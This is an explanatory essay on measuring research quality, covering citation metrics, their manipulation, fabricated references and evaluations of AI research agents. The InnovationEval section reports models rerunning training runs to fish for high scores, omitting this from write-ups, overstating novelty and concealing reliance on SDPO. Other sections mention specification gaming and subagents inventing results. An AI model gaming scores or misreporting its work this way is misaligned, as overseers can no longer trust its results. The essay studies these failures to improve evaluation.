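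Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) found evidence in misprinted citations that researchers cite papers out of habit. One famous physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained an error such as a wrong page number. Only 45 of these errors were different, and one appeared 78 times. People rarely make the same error independently, so most of these researchers had presumably copied the reference from someone else's list. If only those who introduced a new error had looked at the paper, then 45 of the 196, or 23%, had done so. The estimate is rough, because someone can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference to it.

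The most common way to turn a researcher's citations into a score is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 30, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. If the first paper had 3,000 citations instead of 30, the index would still be 4. The index cannot exceed the number of papers, so it favours people who publish a lot over people who publish one or two important papers.

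### Citations compared with reviews and replications

Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of only 0.05 between referees' scores and later citations for the 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Referees also marked whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers this mark predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was the referees' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, which still explains only about 6% of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes referees confident and also attracts citations. Another possibility is that referees feel surer about popular topics, where there are more authors to cite each paper.

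These correlations cannot show whether the referees or the citing authors were better judges, because that requires a separate measure of quality. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used replication as that measure in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. They took 80 papers whose experiments other teams had repeated, all from *Nature*, *Science* or leading psychology and economics journals, and counted their citations up to the end of 2019. Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

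Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the outcomes fairly well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that referees and editors may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they say their data cannot establish the cause.

In a 2024 blog post with the same title, the statistician Andrew Gelman published and agreed with Carol Ting's objection to labeling a paper "replicable" or "nonreplicable" according to whether one repeat reached statistical significance, since another repeat might change the label. Gelman also noticed that the press release wrongly gave the figure as "153 times more" citations instead of 153 more. The objection to the labels has some force, because when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the repeat's effect size instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the association was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057).

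A commenter on Gelman's post raised a separate concern that people who plan replications may pick papers that are both famous and doubtful, which would create the pattern by itself. This is less of a worry here because the three projects took experimental papers from particular journals and years instead of choosing them one by one.

Selection by journals is harder to rule out. Suppose half of all submissions are surprising and half are sound, independently of each other. A journal that accepts any paper that is surprising or sound will publish unsound papers only if they are surprising. If surprising papers attract more citations, the journal's unsound papers will be cited more on average than its sound ones, even though soundness made no difference to citations among the submissions. This is close to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's explanation. If it is right, their result may not apply to preprints,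 which no journal has selected.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that in psychology alone, the citation gap is small and not significant. Other studies also find no clear relationship between citations and reliability. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) examined 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and found that citations were a weak and inconsistent guide to quality. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) found that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. It is therefore uncertain whether unreliable papers get more citations, but there is little support for the common assumption that they get fewer.

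Scientists seem to react somewhat when a result fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% drop in citations, and that the drop grew over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only a few years of data after the replications, so they could easily have missed a slow decline of this size. Even so, a paper that keeps 86% of its citations after a failed replication has not lost much standing.

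### Waiting for citations

Citations also accumulate slowly. According to *Low replicability*, nearly 40% of psychology articles have five or fewer citations after three years, and only 1.3% have more than 50. Very few articles catch up later, but some of those are important. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on what physicists now call entanglement received most of its citations more than half a century after it appeared.

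The delay is a particular problem for judging research agents. Three years after an agent writes a paper, the agent's developers will have replaced the underlying model several times, so the citation count will be evidence about a system that nobody uses.

Citation counts from different fields are not comparable. Suppose two fields stay the same size and their papers cite only work from their own field. If each paper cites 40 others in one field and 15 in the other, the average paper will eventually receive 40 citations in the first and 15 in the second, even if the work is equally good. Growth raises a field's average because there are more new papers to cite each old one. Analysts usually correct for these differences by dividing a paper's count by the average for its field and year. This does not help much within a broad field, where a paper on a fashionable model may have a hundred times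 as many potential citers as one on an obscure algorithm.

### Making and buying citations

Goodhart's law applies to citations as soon as careers depend on them. The easiest way to inflate a citation count is to cite oneself, though much self-citation is legitimate because researchers build on their earlier work. Ioannidis and colleagues (2019) found that among about 100,000 highly cited scientists, a median of 12.7% of citations came from the scientists themselves or their co-authors. For at least 250 of them, the share was over half. Anyone with a good database can subtract these citations from the count.

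Citation rings are harder to spot than self-citation because members cite each other rather than themselves. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then published the best-known journal rankings, suspended four Brazilian journals from those rankings. Their editors had arranged to publish articles that heavily cited one another's journals.

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. They can also sell citations by citing one customer's work in papers they write for another. About 55,000 papers had been retracted when GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* appeared, but people who screen the literature thought several hundred thousand fakes might be in circulation. In 2026, Estonian journalists needed only a few WhatsApp messages, 20 days and $800 to obtain co-authorship of a paper ready for publication,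 according to ERR News' *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results*. Anton Sokolov, a researcher quoted there, found that under 2% of nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science involved authorship violations. He warns that retraction notices reflect only what publishers could prove, so they don't measure how much authorship people sell.

### Experiments on Google Scholar

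Google Scholar is particularly easy to manipulate because it automatically searches the web for documents that look like papers, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Cyril Labbé showed this in 2010 with an invented scientist called Ike Antkare. Labbé used SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsensical computing papers from templates, to produce about 100 papers that cited each other. Antkare soon had an h-index of 94, compared with 84 for Einstein.

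In 2012, Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues posted six fake documents by a fictitious author on a university website. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the team's own research group. Within a month, Google Scholar had added all 774 citations (6 × 129) to the researchers' records.

Language models make fake papers more readable. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 papers under the name of an invented expert on fake news. Each paper cited the other 19, which gave the expert 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Posing as the expert, they then bought 50 more citations from a "citation-boosting" service for $300.

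The h-index is very sensitive to this kind of cheating. Suppose an author has 20 papers with 5 citations each, and therefore an h-index of 5. If 15 generated preprints each cite all 20 papers, every paper has 20 citations and the h-index rises to 20, the maximum for an author with 20 papers. Buying those 300 citations at $6 each would cost $1,800. Generating the 15 preprints with a language model would probably cost much less, because they need no experiments and don't have to be convincing.

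arXiv's limit of two papers a month would slow this down, since one submitter would need eight months to post the 15 preprints. But the author could post them elsewhere, as the experimenters did. Someone who opened the list of citing papers would notice the pattern at once, whereas a committee that looks only at the index would not.

Databases that cover only selected journals are harder to manipulate, but not immune. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during investigations into suspected paper-mill activity and other problems. Web of Science, one of the main selective databases, indexed the journal until May 2025.

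An AI research agent that wrote 100 papers, each citing its earlier ones as relevant work, would have an inflated citation count like Ike Antkare's, even if its developers did not intend to cheat. Developers who report an agent's citations should exclude those from the agent's own papers, and preferably those from other unreviewed AI-written papers.

### References to papers that do not exist

AI can also distort the citation record by accident. When someone asks a language model for references, it may invent a paper with a plausible title and plausible authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that none offered formal references in 3,030 answers unless asked to, and that the invented references appeared when users requested citations.

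Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues measured how many fabricated references reach print. Their study, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. Their program flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated because it could not find the cited titles, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Two experts examined 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Journals had retracted only two of the 619 papers at the time of the audit.

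Language models are the most likely cause of most of these references, given the steep rise since 2023. Some may be authors' own mistakes, as Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) points out, so the study does not show that AI invented all of them.

The true number may be much larger. Topaz's team checked only references that carried a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper, and an invented paper has no DOI of its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references, with or without DOIs. Some real references can't be matched because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was about 1 reference in 260 on arXiv and 1 in 370 in a sample of published biomedical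 papers, compared with 1 in 19,000 for the *PNAS* figure.

The two studies cover different fields and periods, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Zhao and colleagues' method counts invented references that Topaz's could not detect, though it may also count as invented some real papers whose titles a model garbled. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

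Later checks catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv to publication in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Careful scientists can miss them too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that Cho Kyunghyun, a leading AI researcher at New York University, apologized after readers found AI-generated references in a NeurIPS paper he had co-authored.

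An invented reference does not usually add to anyone's citation count, because the cited paper does not exist, but it can still enter citation databases. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of nonexistent works already appear in Google Scholar as references from other papers, so an author who looks one up may conclude that it exists.

The real references that models suggest may affect citation counts more than invented ones do. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the valid references also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models favour highly cited papers even more than people do. Famous papers presumably appear many times in the training data, so models recall them most easily. If authors increasingly take these suggestions, a high citation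 count will partly reflect how famous a paper already was.

*How LLMs Cite* found that keeping only references on which at least three models agreed raised their accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter could strengthen the tendency to cite well-known papers, because models are most likely to agree on those. Looking up each reference in a database works better, since it treats obscure and famous papers alike.

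In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Mohammad Hosseini comments on Topaz's earlier audit of medical papers. He considers invented references the easy part of the problem and worries more about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly made up. Unlike invented references, these add to real papers' citation counts.

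### One method, hundreds of similar papers

The Verge reported that Peter Degen, a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich, had a supervisor who was worried that one of his own papers was getting too many citations. The 2017 paper assessed a statistical method for epidemiological data. It had collected a modest number of citations over the years, then suddenly began receiving new ones constantly. The citing papers all followed the same formula. They took a disease and a population from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large public dataset, and used the method to predict future cases. Degen traced the formula to online tutorials that taught people to produce such papers quickly with ready-made software and AI writing tools.

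Nobody had paid for these citations, and the supervisor had done nothing to attract them. They were accurate in the sense that the citing papers had used the method. But a reader who took the count as a sign of the method's scientific importance would be misled, since many of those papers existed mainly because they were easy to write.

Other public datasets attract similar work. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using NHANES, a large American health survey. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in a little over nine months of 2024. The timing suggests that AI helped write them, but does not prove it. If each paper cites the same few sources on the data and methods, those sources can become highly cited without influencing any other research.

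### Predicted citations as a target

Citations take years to accumulate, so some researchers have trained models to predict how many a paper will get. *From Words to Worth* (2024) does this from a paper's title and abstract, using counts adjusted for field and date. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, each pair matched by field and period, to pick the paper with many more citations. The model did this better than leading general-purpose models. The study then used the model's choices as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas.

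There are good reasons to try this. Citation records are free, cover millions of papers and reflect the choices of far more scientists than any panel could include. Agents also need some way to choose between ideas. Matching the pairs by field and date removes the most obvious unfairness. The human standard is not hard to beat either, since the NeurIPS referees' guesses about impact had a correlation of only 0.16 with later citations.

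Within a field, the second model could learn to raise its score by proposing work on crowded topics, or a dataset or method that many people could cite routinely. It would have little reason to propose repeating someone else's experiment. Yet a repeat can have a high value of information for people who must act on the result, even if few of them write papers that cite it.

A judge that reads only a description of an idea also cannot tell whether the idea will work. Suppose one idea has a 90% chance of working and would then receive 20 citations, while another has a 5% chance and would receive 200. The first would average 18 citations and the second 10. But the judge learned from published papers, most of which report a success, so it may score both ideas as if they had worked and prefer the second. An agent that sometimes invents results would make this worse, because it could report a success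 even if the idea failed.

The judge may also be unreliable on finished AI-written papers. It learned how abstracts relate to citations from papers written by people, most of whom had done the work they described. Complex prose used to predict publication too, until language models let anyone produce it. Predicted citations could fail in the same way, and there would be no warning, because the score is available before any scientist has read the paper.

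A predictor is safer for deciding which results to read first, after someone has checked that the results are correct. Its developers could also have researchers carry out a random sample of the ideas it ranked low. Otherwise, they would never discover which good ideas it had trained their system to avoid.

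## Tests that set an AI system a research problem

Developers partly control which papers can earn acceptances and citations, because outsiders don't see the papers that developers never submit. An evaluator can avoid this selection by choosing the problem beforehand, giving it to the AI system and recording every attempt, so that the number of attempts behind a reported success is known. Grading then becomes the hard part, because a good research question usually has no answer key.

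### Tasks that a program can score

The easiest solution is to use verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score against a fixed measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several kinds. In some, an agent must reproduce a published study from its code and data. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to answer questions better. In other projects, agents rewrite the code of AI agents, and the system keeps the changes that raise the score.

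Agents have beaten human experts on some of these tasks, including speeding up the training of a language model the size of GPT-2 (from 2019) and using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

The company Prime Intellect ran one of these training races, called speedruns, with Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them no internet access. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on changes that other people had already submitted. Prime Intellect found large gaps between the models at every stage, including in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them. But the company is not confident that methods from this kind of race would be useful for training real models.

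A program's score does not show whether an agent had a new idea or only adjusted an old one. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a race to train a network that recognizes small images. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 beat the solution they started from, mostly by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable set a new record by improving a stronger solution that the other two had failed to improve. Someone had to read the code to tell these achievements apart.

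Verifiable tasks take few resources to repeat, everyone gets the same score for the same work, and evaluators can average out luck. In the image race, evaluators ran each solution 200 times, and the average of 200 runs varies by chance about a fourteenth as much as a single run. The main danger is specification gaming, which means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

A fixed measure also leaves out much of what researchers do. Somebody else has already chosen the question, decided that it is worth answering and defined what counts as better. The agent does not have to work out what evidence would settle the question, and it gets little practice in deciding when to stop, because the evaluator sets the time limit and the score shows whether the last change helped. Agents can still misjudge when to stop. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, the evaluators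 had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This prompting makes the comparison of training skill fairer, but it hides a weakness that would matter in unsupervised research.

How much these omissions matter depends on the research. Making AI systems faster and cheaper is a verifiable task. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of Kirgis's co-authors expect quick progress there but doubt that such tasks alone will lead to explosive progress in AI.

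### Open problems with machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker can grade answers to problems nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used one to test five models on 68 open conjectures from Bloom's collection of Erdős problems. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

They started from Tao's complaint that most evidence about AI and open problems did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes and not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or how much human mathematicians helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. This last problem is an example of contamination, which means that the answer, or much of it, was in the AI system's training data or in sources it could look up.

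Bloom had criticized the use of his website as a test of AI, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this test he therefore picked the hardest and most interesting of 652 open problems. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

Adamczewski and Bloom wrote each conjecture in Lean, using existing formal statements where they could, and Bloom checked the 18 that a program had translated for the test. A model could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics preprints dated up to 2022. A separate program compared the proof's statement with a trusted copy, so that a model could not pass by changing the conjecture. The program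 also rejected any extra axioms and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

One of the two, problem 74, concerns graphs, or networks of points and links. Suppose that any *n* points of an infinite graph can be coloured with two colours, so that linked points always differ, after deleting a limited number of links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly this limit grows with *n*. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the limit grows slowly enough. The other, problem 126, concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from any *n* whole numbers. Astra proved Erdős's conjecture that this number eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*.

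OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the evaluators metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost at most $300, which excluded a third solution that had cost $405.

That solution was to problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and which he called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks for *n* whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, with the largest number, *N*, as small as possible. Powers of 2 work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that *N* could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that *N* can be smaller than any given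 fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

Adamczewski and Bloom were right to exclude this result from the score, even though it was probably the most striking, because the other models had stopped at $300. They reported it separately, along with further attempts that used larger budgets and different settings. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the problems it solved, including those in the main test.

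| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The difference between Astra and the other four models is very likely real, at least for problems 74 and 126. Two successes against none could easily be luck when each model tries each problem only once, but in repeated attempts Astra solved these two problems all ten times, each time for less than $300. If the other four models were equally good at these problems, they would be very unlikely to all fail at both.

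The extra attempts also show that Astra's success depended heavily on the problem. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, the evaluators tried 56 between two and five times, making 172 attempts in all. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one solution would have been 97%. Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and solved five conjectures, or about $44,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution under the rules of the main test, which they consider modest for an important open problem.

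The test may underestimate what the models can do. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. It also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians would value that result.

Bloom admits that his choice of problems was very personal. Seven of the 68 conjectures are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, so one new idea could conceivably raise the score by ten percentage points. Three more conjectures give different answers to the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A proof of any one of them would settle all three.

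A solution to an open problem may not contain a significant new idea either. Even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method that everybody missed, and experts need time to judge whether a solution does more than that. Bloom has written informal accounts of the five solutions, but he regards these accounts as placeholders until human experts prepare full papers. Future models may learn the solutions in training, so evaluators will have to remove the solved problems before comparing new models.

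Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. Every model in this test was given the statement it had to work on. A model that solved a conjecture may have had to find good lemmas along the way, so the test covers part of this skill, but not choosing a worthwhile subject.

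### Rediscovering what people have just found

When a model fails to solve an open problem, the problem may be too hard for anyone. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by using a problem that people have recently solved, provided the model hasn't seen the solution.

The First Proof project sets AI systems research problems in mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved in their own research. The proofs were short, and the mathematicians had never put them online. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and 30 experts refereed the 39 submissions. For seven of the problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that such problems may no longer be hard enough to test the best systems.

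*ResearchGym* (2026), by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, applies a similar idea to AI research. It gives an agent the data, scoring scripts and older comparison methods from a published paper, but withholds the paper's own method. The agent then has up to 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to find its own method. It should at least beat the older methods and aim for the standard set by the human authors' method.

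An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the human authors, so reporting only that run would have been very misleading. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the low success rate is weak evidence about current models.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares a training method invented by an AI system with one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports its first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

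Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and left out gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, Sol's method would have scored 53.5 on the generous assessment and 51.5 on the stricter one.

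The stricter figure is fairer, because computing time is the main resource that training uses, and an existing method might also improve if it ran for longer. Even the remaining 15% probably reflects little invention, since Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model it was training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

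Owen and Bye think this was probably an attempt to game the score, though they can't rule out confusion. In either case, an evaluator can guard against it by retraining the final method several times and averaging the results, as the organizers of the image race did.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Individual statements were not exactly false, but together they would have misled a reader. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of using them.

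By the time Owen and Bye finished the study, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", but did not mention SDPO in its report or say that its work was based on an earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but it still did not match the original result.

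Because these models already had information about the method, their results cannot show whether they could have invented it. The results do show that the models had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea. Rediscovery tests can also become outdated quickly. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and by October the test could no longer measure invention in the newest models.

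SDPO is also a hard standard to match because it is one of the field's successes. Researchers publish a method like SDPO because it worked, while others presumably spent the same months on ideas that did not. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match it. The comparison would be more informative if several human experts had attempted the same task with the same resources. The test has also used only one paper, though Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others.

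### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues developed the shadow evaluation to test agents on more open questions than how to improve a score on a known measure. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if refereeing it for a conference. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders have spent months on the question, so they know it much better than most referees would.

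Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Personas asks whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. TabPFN, named after a model that makes predictions from tables of data, asks for an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm must work without access to the right answers, and it should use the model's internal workings.

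The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits, its own computer and full internet access. Each could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. The authors gave the agents' work low grades.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
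| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their literature reviews impressed the original authors, who noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result its grader considered relevant.

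Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, did not find creative ways to repair weak research designs, persisted with approaches that were not working, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions.

The TabPFN run illustrates the first three. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left, but it stopped looking for approaches and began to argue that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could do better than ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because six failures don't show that every approach would fail.

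An AI reviewer had made the same objection, writing that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show there was no advantage. The agents received many such criticisms, and their own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was defensible, but they needed better experiments. This helps explain why the Personas grader, David Africa, found the writing "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done".

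The AI reviewers were partly responsible. They listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents relied too much on its assessment and cited it in their final reports.

The agents also ended their research early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available. Both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer still rated a weak reject, and listed the experiments they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day, which is included in the six days, but the results hardly improved. The final papers also exceeded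 the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to get a more attractive result. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, the helpers to which the main agent delegates work, did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught every case. Owen and Bye's findings were quite different. This may be because the agents in InnovationEval had a number to beat, while those in the shadow evaluation had to write a good paper. But the two tests also used different models and instructions, so it is hard to be sure.

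The study's most obvious limit is its sample of only two papers. An agent that succeeded at half of all such questions would still fail at both a quarter of the time. The logs add to the evidence from the two grades because they show the same mistakes in both runs. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This time, the agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing, and it spent all $3,000 in just over two days. However, it found and used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

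The graders knew who had written the papers and were also co-authors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to the point of runaway superintelligence. This doubt could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the logs.

These biases are unlikely to explain the results fully. The grades were well below the threshold for acceptance, and the AI reviewers, which had no stake in the question, raised many of the same objections. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft it saw and might have rejected a good paper too. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, so the group did not consider failure certain. Most of those who answered a question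 about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic.

However, the test did not compare the agents with humans working under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows how other experts would have done in six days with the same resources. The agents also had to hand in a paper, even if they had nothing worth publishing. Future evaluators could let agents report that they have nothing worth publishing, and could ask graders to judge the agent's paper together with other researchers' attempts without telling them which is which.

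Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Evaluators can use a new unpublished paper each time, so this kind of test remains valid after models learn the old answers. The main drawback is that experts need days to grade a paper properly.

Other evidence from late 2026 covers newer models but shorter or more ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

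Progress this fast suggests that results from the middle of 2026 may soon be out of date. But OpenAI's agents did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. Someone at OpenAI had also already decided that each task was worth doing. An agent that can reliably do a day's work may still be unable to tell, two days into a week-long project, that the project needs a different approach.

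### Protein designs in the laboratory

In experimental sciences, researchers can also grade an AI system's ideas by testing them in a laboratory. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with proteins designed by its general-purpose GPT-6 models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes the tests, which OpenAI ran with a research partner, Onava.

A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their sequence helps determine how the chain folds. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialized biology model then produced amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make.

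Onava tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). A random protein would almost never bind to a chosen site on a chosen target, so this is evidence that the designs were useful. The laboratory result also doesn't depend on the quality of the writing or a referee's opinion.

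The 10.9% figure is much harder to interpret by itself, because it depends on how the team chose the candidates. Suppose a system produces 10,000 designs, of which 100 would bind. A loose filter that keeps 80% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones would send 575 to the laboratory, and 14% of those would bind. A strict filter that keeps 50% of the good designs and 1% of the bad ones would send 149, and 34% would bind. The strict filter more than doubles the hit rate, even though it starts with the same designs and discards more of the good ones.

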